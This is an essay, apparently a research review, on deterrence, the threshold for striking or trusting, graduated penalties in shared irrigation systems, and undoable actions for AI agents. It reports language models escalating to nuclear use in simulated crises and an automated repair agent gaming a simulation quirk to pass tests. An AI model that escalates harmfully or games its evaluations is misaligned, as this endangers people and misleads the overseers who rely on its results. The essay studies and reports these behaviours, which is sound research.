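Hiding the totals made every strike risky, because an attacker could not tell whether the other player had at least as many rockets. Even a 10 percent chance of this adds A$2.85 to the expected cost of a strike, nearly tripling it. This protected players who had bought very few rockets, since nobody could tell who they were. But it did not reduce spending on rockets, which averaged A$7.60 per player in the hidden version and A$7.22 in the baseline.

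The players knew that their opponents could buy rockets but not how many they had bought, so the result doesn't contradict Schelling's argument that a country should let its opponent know that its forces are protected. A player would have gained nothing from hiding rockets if the opponent had no idea that rockets existed. Missile submarines deter in a similar way, because the enemy knows that they exist but not where they are.

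The unequal version gave one player half a rocket at the start. Because players could buy only whole rockets, the two players could never have equal numbers, and one side could always strike safely. Nine of the players who started ahead struck in the first round and eight more struck later. In another four pairs, the player who started ahead neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the weaker player overtook and ruined them. The players who struck at once were afraid of being overtaken in this way, which did happen, but only in a few pairs.

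Nine pairs stayed at peace, and in seven of them the gap was at least one and a half rockets. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the gap was only half a rocket. A player who leads by half a rocket and does nothing for one round can be behind in the next. A player who leads by one and a half can wait to see whether the other buys a rocket, and still be ahead if that happens. The extra rocket costs A$1, which is less than a strike, so a player who struck in the first round passed up a cheaper way to be safe, at least for the moment. However, the players chose their own margins, so those who stayed at peace may just have been more patient.

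The last version kept the half-rocket advantage but let the two players trade. In each round they had 60 seconds to agree on how to divide A$7. If they failed, each kept only the lottery prize. A strike ended all trading. Strikes occurred in 7 of 26 pairs, compared with 21 of 30 without trade.

Trade made peace more valuable, so a needless strike cost more. If the players split the A$7 evenly, each earns A$3.50 a round instead of about A$2.50. A player who strikes with ten rounds to go loses about A$10 in trade plus the A$1.50 fee. Being ruined at that point costs A$39.50, so the threshold is 11.50 / 39.50, or 29 percent, compared with about 5 percent without trade. Unlike a penalty for false alarms, trade raises the threshold while leaving both players better off.

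Bargaining may also have made the players less suspicious. Nearly 90 percent of final demands in the peaceful pairs were for exactly half, and a partner who asks for half every round doesn't look like someone about to strike. Eight peaceful pairs stayed only half a rocket apart in almost every round, a gap that had usually led to a strike when there was no trade. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the extra money and the reassurance.

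The experiment also cannot show whether resilience makes people patient, because Abbink and colleagues never varied the victim's loss alone. They changed what players knew, who was ahead and how much peace was worth. A player who expected to keep half of the winnings after being struck might have waited longer, or might have been just as frightened. The game also made retaliation automatic, so a ruined player did not have to decide whether to hit back. Wohlstetter had listed that decision among the hurdles a real retaliatory force must clear.

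### Striking in the first second

The preemptive strike game, which Simunovic and two colleagues introduced in 2013, is faster and isolates fear better. Two players each start with 500 yen and a button they can press. If neither presses, both keep their money. A player who presses pays 100 yen, and the other loses 400. If both press, only the earlier press counts.

To test for spite, Simunovic and colleagues had some participants face an opponent who had no button to attack with, and only one of 26 attacked. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports that nearly half attacked when both players had a button. Almost everyone who pressed the button did so within the first second.

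The payoffs give an exact threshold for pressing if two players who both press are equally likely to be first. A player who waits loses 400 yen if the other attacks. A player who presses loses 100 if the other does not attack and an average of 250 if the other does. The cost of a false alarm, a, is therefore 100, and the cost of a missed threat, m, is 400 − 250 = 150. Pressing is better when the chance of an attack is above 100 / 250, or 40 percent. The actual attack rate was close to 40 percent, so a player who correctly guessed how likely others were to attack out of fear would have had about as much reason to press as to wait.

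Taking away the opponent's button removes the threat, so it can't show how people respond to a threat that is merely less harmful. Mifune and colleagues came a little closer to testing this. They had 399 students play as individuals or in groups of three, and recorded the decisions of 50 individuals or groups in each of the four combinations of player and opponent. Each group member could lose 400 yen, the same amount as a person playing alone. The researchers expected people to fear groups more and therefore attack them more often.

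Instead, about 40 percent attacked when individuals faced each other, and the rate was much the same when groups faced groups or an individual faced a group. Only groups facing a single person attacked more, at about twice that rate. Mifune and colleagues suggested that a group might feel more threatened because it could lose 1,200 yen in total while its opponent could lose only 400. But groups facing other groups could also lose 1,200 yen, and they did not attack more often. The group's cost of attacking had also tripled, to 300 yen, so the threshold was still 40 percent. Mifune and colleagues also suggested that groups expected a lone opponent to panic, which would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack, not of the harm it would do.

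*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, again found that fear, not spite, caused attacks. Whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group or another did not affect attacks, but the groups were created only for the experiment and had no history.

None of these experiments varied the 400 yen that a victim lost, although doing so would be a simple way to test the value of resilience. If the victim lost 200 yen instead, a player who pressed the button against an attacker would lose an average of 150. The cost of a missed threat would fall to 50, and the threshold would rise from 40 to 67 percent. Players who followed the rule and expected an attack rate of 40 percent would then wait.

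### The power to punish a betrayal

Retaliation can also make people more willing to trust, even if it doesn't make them safer. *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining* (van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a trust game. Each of 84 students could divide 20 chips with another person or let that person divide 60. Letting the other person divide the chips could leave both better off, but that person might keep everything.

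In the usual version of the game, students had to accept the other person's division, and half of them chose to trust. In a second version, students could reject the division and halve both shares, and 76 percent trusted. In a third, rejecting it left both people with nothing, and 81 percent trusted. The difference between the last two versions was too small to be statistically reliable, so having some power to punish seems to have mattered more than how severe the punishment was.

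Students expected more from the other person when they had this power, but it did not reduce what they would lose if betrayed. A student who kept all 20 chips was sure of 20. One who trusted a fair person would get 30, and one who trusted a complete cheat would get nothing in any version, because rejecting the division could not bring back the lost chips. The threshold for refusing to trust was therefore 10 / 30, or 33 percent, in all three versions. On average, students expected to receive 16 of the 60 chips when they had no power to punish, 22 when they could halve the shares and 24 when they could wipe them out.

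Their estimates were too pessimistic, and the threat was unnecessary. In a second experiment, van Dijk and colleagues had 156 other students divide the 60 chips. They handed over about 27 on average, and the amount did not differ reliably with the other side's power to punish. The students cared more about avoiding a rejection when it could hurt them, but most were already prepared to share almost equally. Everyone received the same €3.50, so people might share less generously when large sums are at stake.

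Insurance reduces the cost of a missed threat more directly. If an insurer paid the student 10 chips after a complete betrayal, the cost would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise from 33 to 50 percent. Van Dijk and colleagues report that Lenton and Mosley tried something like this in 2011 and found that people trusted more when they could insure themselves against betrayal, and that they would pay for the insurance. Of the experiments on people described here, this one best supports the idea that protection makes trust easier.

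### Changing only the loss from being exploited

Prisoner's Dilemma experiments can vary that loss with more precision. Gächter and colleagues, who found no reliable effect, used four pairs of games that differed only in how little a cooperator got when the other player defected. In one pair, two defectors got 200 points each, while a cooperator facing a defector got 90 in one game and 20 in the other. The loss from being exploited was thus 110 points in the first and 180 in the second. In all four pairs, the larger loss was about 64 percent bigger than the smaller one. Averaging the four pairs gives these cooperation rates:

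| Participants | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 162 students, each playing all eight games | 38% | 36% |
| 160 online workers, each playing all eight games | 50% | 48% |
| 1,609 online workers, each playing one game | 56% | 55% |

Players' guesses about how likely the other was to cooperate did not reliably change either.

Mengel found the opposite, that the risk of being exploited matters, in a study of 96 games played by more than 3,500 people in six countries. According to Mengel's post on the LSE's business blog, women seemed especially sensitive to this risk, cooperating more than the average man when it was low and less when it was high.

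One of Mengel's examples is the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, so the cost of a missed threat is zero. The temptation to steal is large, but contestants split surprisingly often.

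The kind of game may help reconcile the two findings. Gächter and colleagues restricted their analysis to games in which two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector do. In a separate analysis of 30 of Mengel's games that did not meet this condition, the estimated effect of the risk was about four times as large, although there were too few games to be sure. *Golden Balls* does not meet the condition either, because the contestants receive the whole jackpot between them unless both steal. Reducing the loss from being exploited may help mainly in games like these, where exploiting a cooperator does not reduce the pair's total earnings.

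Even the games that pass the test are a poor guide to crises like the preemptive strike game, in which nobody is tempted to exploit a peaceful opponent. When fear is the main reason to attack, protection can remove more of the motive.

### Language models in games with payoffs

Results from people do not carry over reliably to language models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open models with earlier human data over 100 rounds. In one of its two set-ups, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time and several models more than 80 percent.

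Models also differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

These games usually lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number in advance. A player who defected early could expect the other to retaliate, but nobody could punish a defection in the last round. The models responded to this very differently.

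| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperates | Cooperates after the other defects | Cooperates in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation had restrained it. GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected, whatever the other player had done. An agent that relied on the threat of retaliation would have had some protection against Gemini 3 Pro until the last round and almost none against GPT-5 Nano. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when it could have defected without punishment. The exact rates are uncertain because Affonso ran the most capable models only once against each opponent in each game, and those opponents followed fixed strategies.

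An operator can't assume that a new version of a model will behave like the old one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over a similar period. An agent that based its threshold for trusting others on experience with one version would need to reconsider that threshold after an upgrade.

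Affonso's games included harsher and milder Prisoner's Dilemmas and a riskier Stag Hunt, which could help show how models respond to the loss from being exploited. But the headline cooperation rates pool several games, so they do not isolate the effect of that loss. Han and colleagues scaled all the payoffs together, so their results do not isolate it either, but they did find a sign that models can misread small stakes. When no payoff in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative.

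None of these three studies shows what happens when only the harm from a missed threat changes. The medical triage experiments changed how harmful a miss was relative to a false alarm, but they involved no adversary. This evidence leaves open whether a model would trust a possibly hostile agent more readily if the model had less to lose.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations come closer to the choice between striking and waiting, although they change many things at once. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

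On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then chose both a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. Occasionally the simulation replaced one side's action with a more aggressive one. Only that side knew it was an accident, so its opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack.

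Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never reached it, Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly.

One of the seven scenarios was about fear of a first strike. Gemini's deliberate choice of all-out war came in this scenario, by the fourth turn. In a game against Gemini in the same scenario, Claude recognised the security dilemma without being taught to look for it. It reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

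Threats of nuclear retaliation did not restrain the models much. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. Monash students never struck in the baseline game when a strike would certainly ruin them, but they could see that outcome on the screen, whereas the models had to judge whether a threat was serious. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its rivals in the open-ended games but lost every one, because its opponents had learned that it was unlikely to use that power.

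GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero in the open-ended games to 75 percent in those with deadlines, where its escalation surprised opponents that had relied on its earlier restraint. A model that expects to lose when time runs out has less reason to wait, as does a government that expects to lose its missiles. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Certain defeat at a known time is also different from a possible surprise attack.

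*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games, which makes it easier to change one part of a crisis. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a nuclear attack more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

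Some versions of each escalation question added that the situation endangered the country's survival. This is close to raising the cost of a missed threat, and three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often in these versions. But these versions also mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, so the models may have reacted to that suggestion instead of the danger.

A cleaner test would change only whether the country's retaliatory force could survive a surprise attack. A model that followed the threshold rule would be more willing to wait when the force was safe. Researchers would have to ask each version of the question many times, since all five answers to the same escalation question agreed in only 43 percent of cases.

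## Small first penalties in repeated games and shared resources

A country that fears a surprise attack may get only one chance to respond. But farmers who share a canal deal with each other for years, so they can punish a first offence lightly and a repeat offence more heavily. A light first penalty is a form of reversible first response, and it does little harm if the offence was a mistake.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

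The best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes a defection immediately and forgives as soon as the other player cooperates.

Suppose a player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator (T), 3 if both cooperate (R), 1 if both defect (P) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (S). A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake in round 3.

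| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

From round 4 on, each defection is a punishment for the previous one, and the players average 2.5 points instead of 3. A second mistake may end the retaliation or leave both players defecting for 1 point each. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run. The average is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes only delay this result. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that errors greatly lower tit-for-tat's score even when they are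 extremely rare.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors also reduced people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit-for-tat, and they recommended generosity as the remedy. Knowing that mistakes happen can also help. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, resumed cooperating after a defection once researchers told it that players sometimes make mistakes. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in people.

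### How much a player can afford to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. If two players both use it and one defects by mistake, the resulting feud ends the first time either player forgives a defection. Counting the original mistake, the feud lasts 1/g rounds on average, which is three rounds if g is 1/3 and ten if g is 0.1.

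Too much forgiveness makes cheating profitable. Consider a cheat who defects once against a generous player and then goes back to cooperating. The cheat gains T − R in the first round. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the cheat then gets S instead of R. If the game is likely to go on for a long time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ (1 − g) × (R − S)

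which gives the limit:

**g ≤ 1 − (T − R) / (R − S)**

A cheat could also defect in every round, getting T whenever the other player forgives and P otherwise. Cooperation pays at least as well if gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or

**g ≤ (R − P) / (T − P)**

The generous player has to stay within both limits. With the payoffs above, these are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the player can forgive at most one defection in three. Molander likewise concluded that some generosity repairs tit-for-tat without inviting exploitation.

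The limit is lower if the relationship may end soon. If each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the expected punishment shrinks by a tenth and the limit falls to about 0.26. Having many partners can also lower it. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* examines players whose treatment in one game affects how they behave in another. The more this happens, and the more partners each player has, the less generous cooperators can be before someone who always defects does better than they do.

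### Why resilient players may have to forgive less

If both players become more resilient, so that being exploited leaves them with 0.5 points instead of 0, the limit on forgiveness falls from 1/3 to 1 − 2/2.5 = 0.2, even though they have less to lose. This happens because a player in this game punishes a cheat by exploiting the cheat for a round, so reducing the loss from exploitation also weakens the punishment.

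| Payoff from being exploited (S) | Highest safe g | Average length of a feud at that g | Points the pair loses per round | Total loss from one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3 rounds | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5 rounds | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 21 rounds | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Resilience still reduces the total loss, but by much less than it would if the players could keep forgiving a third of defections. In that case, raising S to 0.5 would halve the loss to 1.5.

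The problem comes from the cheat's resilience, not the victim's. If only A becomes resilient, A can forgive B as often as before, because B still suffers the full punishment, but B has to forgive A less often. As with missile shields, the protection does harm because it also covers an aggressor. If it protected only against unprovoked betrayals, the limit on forgiveness would stay at 1/3 and the victim would still be better off.

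### Light fines for stealing water

Communities can avoid this problem by imposing fines, which don't depend on how much the victim suffered. They can also punish a little every time, unlike generous tit-for-tat, which at random either retaliates fully or not at all.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without ruining them. She listed eight features that seemed to explain their success. The fifth was graduated sanctions, penalties that depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. First offenders usually paid very little, while repeat offenders paid much more.

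In most of the Japanese villages that Ostrom described, mounted guards patrolled the common land and could settle an occasional offence by demanding cash and sake, which they kept. The village also seized the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay a fine to recover any tools and horses. For the worst offences, the village could shun or banish the offender. One guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had chosen the wrong date. As punishment, they had to make a donation to the village school.

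Ostrom gave two reasons for making the first penalty small. A heavy fine on someone who normally obeys the rules but is in desperate trouble causes resentment and may make that person less cooperative in future. A small fine is also enough to show that somebody noticed the offence. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, added that the first penalty is often too small to make cheating unprofitable on its own. It works mainly by showing the offender that other cheats would probably be caught too and that the community is still willing to trust.

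Small first penalties work only if people usually notice cheating. On many irrigation canals, the next farmer in line waits for the water and can see whether the previous farmer takes too long. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey, who rotated fishing sites, could watch for cheating in the same way.

Farmers in Mula, a town in southeastern Spain, bought irrigation water at a weekly auction, but a thief could take it by opening the gate beside a field. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2024) covers all 282 trials that the town's water court held between 1851 and 1948. The judges could fine a thief up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wages for a labourer. The average fine was 5 pesetas, or a day's wages, but repeat offenders paid 20 to 25. In August 1906 the court fined several first offenders 2 pesetas each and warned them that the next fine would be larger.

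A thief also had to pay the victim for the water, an average of 11 pesetas that did not depend on the thief's record. This compensation made theft less harmful to the victim without reducing the punishment, the kind of protection the players in the repeated game lacked.

Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that the light fines served as insurance. A poor farmer who couldn't raise cash for the auction in a dry week could steal enough water to save his trees, then pay for it later along with a small fine. The court convicted only about two people a year in a community of roughly 500 farmers. Only seven cases involved repeat offenders, so the evidence that penalties rose with a farmer's record of offenses is thin, though consistent.

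### Whether graduated penalties explain success

Ostrom called the list of features speculative, and later work gives mixed support to graduated penalties. In *Taking sanctioning seriously* (2021), De Moor, Farjam and colleagues examined the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Graduated penalties accounted for about 7 percent of cases in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and none in England. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty attached.

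When Dutch commoners used graduated penalties, these could rise steeply. In 1806 the commoners of Raalterwoold set a fine of 2 guilders for taking manure from the common, 6 for a second offence and 12 for any after that. In Coevorden, the owner of unbranded animals paid one daalder, then another, and then lost the animals. Many of Coevorden's graduated penalties dealt with immediate dangers to crops and livestock, such as broken fences and unburied carcasses. De Moor and colleagues concluded that graduated penalties had not played an important role.

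Their evidence counts against the idea that communities need written scales of graduated penalties, but it shows little about what judges did. Mula's bylaws set a standard fine of 25 pesetas, and the judges lowered it for first offenders at their own discretion, so the graduated penalties don't appear in the bylaws.

Castellón, another Spanish irrigation community, raises a different doubt, about whether light penalties need to escalate. Ostrom cited its fine books from 1443 and 1486, which show light fines and little theft. She estimated that farmers stole water on fewer than 1 percent of their opportunities, though the guards must have missed some thefts. But according to Donna and Espín-Sánchez, the historian who studied those books found that even people who offended several times in a year escaped heavy punishment. Light penalties therefore seem to have worked there without much escalation,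 perhaps because the guards were so active that about a third of the farmers had a run-in with one each year.

Ostrom and De Moor both studied mainly communities that had survived, so their cases can't show whether communities with graduated penalties lasted longer than those without. A simulation can include the failures. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), a simulated planner searched for good rules for a shared resource and arrived at graduated penalties. This makes it more plausible that they are useful, but simulated users don't feel the resentment that Ostrom thought light fines avoided.

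### The patient exploiter

A cheat who knows that small offences bring small penalties may commit many of them. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes tit-for-two-tats, a forgiving strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row. A cheat can exploit it by defecting every other round, which never triggers retaliation. With the payoffs used above, the cheat averages 4 points a round and the victim 1.5.

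The usual reply is that penalties should rise with the offender's whole record, not just the last move or two. If an honest player defects by mistake in 2 percent of rounds, the chance of six or more mistakes in 100 rounds is only about 1.5 percent. A player who forgives five defections and severely punishes the sixth will rarely punish an honest partner severely. A cheat can still exploit this by defecting five times, gaining 2 points each time, but 10 points is little compared with the 300 available from cooperation.

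In Mula, the record made even a first theft cost more than its fine. Suppose a farmer with a clean record sees a 50 percent chance of desperately needing water again. Stealing now brings a fine of 5 pesetas and raises the fine for the next theft from 5 to 25. That adds an expected 10 pesetas, so the real penalty is 15. Donna and Espín-Sánchez point out that a farmer with no pressing need would be foolish to use up the one low fine.

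This reply depends on the community recognising repeat offenders. Mula's judges were local farmers who knew who had stolen before. A cheat who could return under a new name would always be treated as a first offender, and one who spread small thefts over many victims might escape notice unless the victims compared records.

A patient exploiter might also keep a clean record until a single betrayal is worth more than all future cooperation. No later penalty can deter that betrayal, so light first penalties are safe only if the community can survive the first offence. Resilience is therefore still valuable, even though it can weaken punishment between two players. Mula's judges didn't treat every first offence lightly. When five wealthy men plotted to block the main canal and cheat in the auction, the court fined them an average of 65 pesetas each, well over the usual maximum.

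### Osgood's plan for reducing tension

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood applied a similar idea to the Cold War, but with growing concessions instead of growing penalties. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises it, one side announces small conciliatory moves in advance, and makes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. It carries out each announced move without waiting for a deal, to show the other side that it keeps its promises.

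Osgood insisted that no concession should reduce a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The country should take real risks, but none that could ruin it. A risk-free gesture proves nothing. Retaliatory forces make his plan possible because they limit what a rival can gain by exploiting a concession.

The threshold formula shows why the size of the step matters. Suppose a country gains 4 from a concession if its rival reciprocates and loses 1 if the rival takes advantage. The country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 80 percent. Complete disarmament might gain it 40 if the rival reciprocated but lose it 1,000 otherwise, so even a 4 percent chance of exploitation would rule it out. A deeply suspicious government can therefore still reasonably take the small first step, and the rival's response gives it evidence about whether to take a larger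 one.

That evidence can be misleading. A hostile government could match several minor concessions to win a major one, just as a patient cheat could build up a clean record before cheating. Osgood's condition protects against the worst outcome, because even a country deceived at a late stage could still retaliate.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of the plan in the laboratory, mostly in the 1970s, using repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Announcing cooperative intentions increased cooperation when the player then acted on them, and repeated conciliatory moves built trust. Players were less likely to exploit a conciliatory opponent who was as powerful as they were, which supports Osgood's insistence on keeping the means to retaliate. But the subjects were mainly students playing for small stakes, often against a programmed opponent that never wavered,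 whereas a real government might waver under pressure from its generals and voters.

Governments have tried something close to the plan. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its short-range nuclear weapons and take its bombers off alert. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The United States kept its missile submarines at sea throughout, so neither offer put its ability to retaliate at risk. Both offers also came when Soviet leaders may already have been ready to reciprocate, the first within a year of the Cuban missile crisis and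 the second as the Soviet Union was falling apart.

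## AI agents whose actions can be undone

A software agent can sometimes return to the state it was in before it trusted another agent, whereas a government that withdraws a concession can't undo having offered it. If an AI agent saves a copy of its files before another agent edits them, it can restore the copy when the edits turn out to be malicious. This makes a missed threat less harmful, so it becomes reasonable to trust more strangers. An agent can also undo its own precautions, such as suspending another agent's access. Because that makes a false alarm less harmful, it is also reasonable to suspend more suspects.

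### Checkpoints and compensating actions

Rollback restores a computer system to its state before an action. It requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of part of the system, and can restore only what the checkpoint covered. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems and found three levels of coverage.

| What the checkpoint saves | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
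| The agent's own progress, such as messages, results and pending tasks | LangGraph, a framework for building agents | Files and running programs |
| The files the agent is working on | Cline, a coding assistant | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
| A whole virtual computer, including its memory | E2B, a service that rents isolated computers to agents | Everything outside that computer |

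None of these reverses the agent's effects on the outside world. If the agent sent an email or paid a bill after the checkpoint, a rollback doesn't recall the email or return the money.

For actions like these, the agent needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one it cannot erase. Database researchers worked out a systematic way to use them in the 1980s, called the saga pattern. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for teams of agents that run on language models. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step with its own compensating action, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step j fails, the agent runs

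Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train booking fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Chang and Geng's system also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out which bookings a failure affects.

A saga undoes a job by cancelling its completed steps, which leaves effects that a true rollback would not. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and other people can see the half-finished job and act on it before the agent cancels anything.

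The agent also has to decide how far back to go. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. Under its rule, the agent returns to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that it cannot exactly reverse. In tests with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting over, while discarding about a fifteenth as many finished steps.

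### How STRATUS repairs a cloud service

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faulty cloud services without human help. It measures how severe a fault is by a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity, and it counts a complete outage as infinitely severe. Two of its agents detect and diagnose faults but cannot change anything. A third attempts repairs as follows:

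1. It records the state of the service and the severity of the fault.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands. The system stacks up a record of each change, with the newest on top.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than at the start, it keeps the changes.
5. If the severity is higher, a fourth agent works down the stack and reverses each change, newest first. The repair agent can then try another plan.

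In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity starts at 15. The agent shuts a service down, installs a faulty version of the software and restarts the service. By then the severity has reached 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another example, a successful repair raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. An agent that couldn't undo its work would have good reason to avoid a repair that first makes things worse.

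Under these rules, no completed attempt leaves the fault worse than it was at the start. This holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the service in the meantime. STRATUS therefore lets only one agent make changes at a time and rejects commands it cannot reverse. It makes some destructive commands reversible, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

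Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 simulated faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then removed parts of it to see what they contributed.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 13 (69%) | 13.5 minutes |
| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 3 of 13 (23%) | 20.4 minutes |
| Makes only one attempt | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1.2 minutes |

Retrying alone helped little, because each failed repair tended to leave the service harder to fix. The best rival agent repaired six of the 13 faults. On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired half, but in eight cases it exploited a quirk of the simulation, in which restarting a component made the fault disappear.

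These faults were accidents, but an attacker could exploit the way STRATUS measures severity. Someone who quietly copied the customer database would trigger no alerts and slow nothing down, so nothing would prompt the system to undo anything.

### Which actions an agent can undo

To reject commands that it can't undo, STRATUS has to know in advance which ones they are. Several recent classifications are meant to provide this information. Zhai and colleagues use four classes, and the table below gives examples of each.

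| Class | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Editing a record after saving the old version | Put the old version back |
| Compensable | Sending a payment that the recipient is willing to refund | Obtain the refund, perhaps minus a fee |
| Irreversible | Publishing a secret, such as a password | Nobody can make its readers forget it |

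A payment can belong to either of the last two classes. Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible, since the sender can no longer call it back. A refund then depends on the recipient's goodwill, unless the recipient has put up a deposit that guarantees it. A leaked password is worse, because changing it doesn't undo anything somebody has already done with it.

Zhai and colleagues point out that a more intelligent agent would face the same limits, because planning cannot unsend an email. Better tools can help, for example by adding a way to cancel an order. An agent can also leave its irreversible steps until last, which gives it more time to find out whether it is dealing with a hostile agent.

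In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for calling an action exactly reversible. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for the least recoverable, including those that disclose information to outsiders. About 62 percent only read, and 115 of the 203 that could change something went into R4.

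Those ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with only 75. Sufi moved 67 of the other 73 to a less recoverable class, so the drafts may well overstate recoverability.

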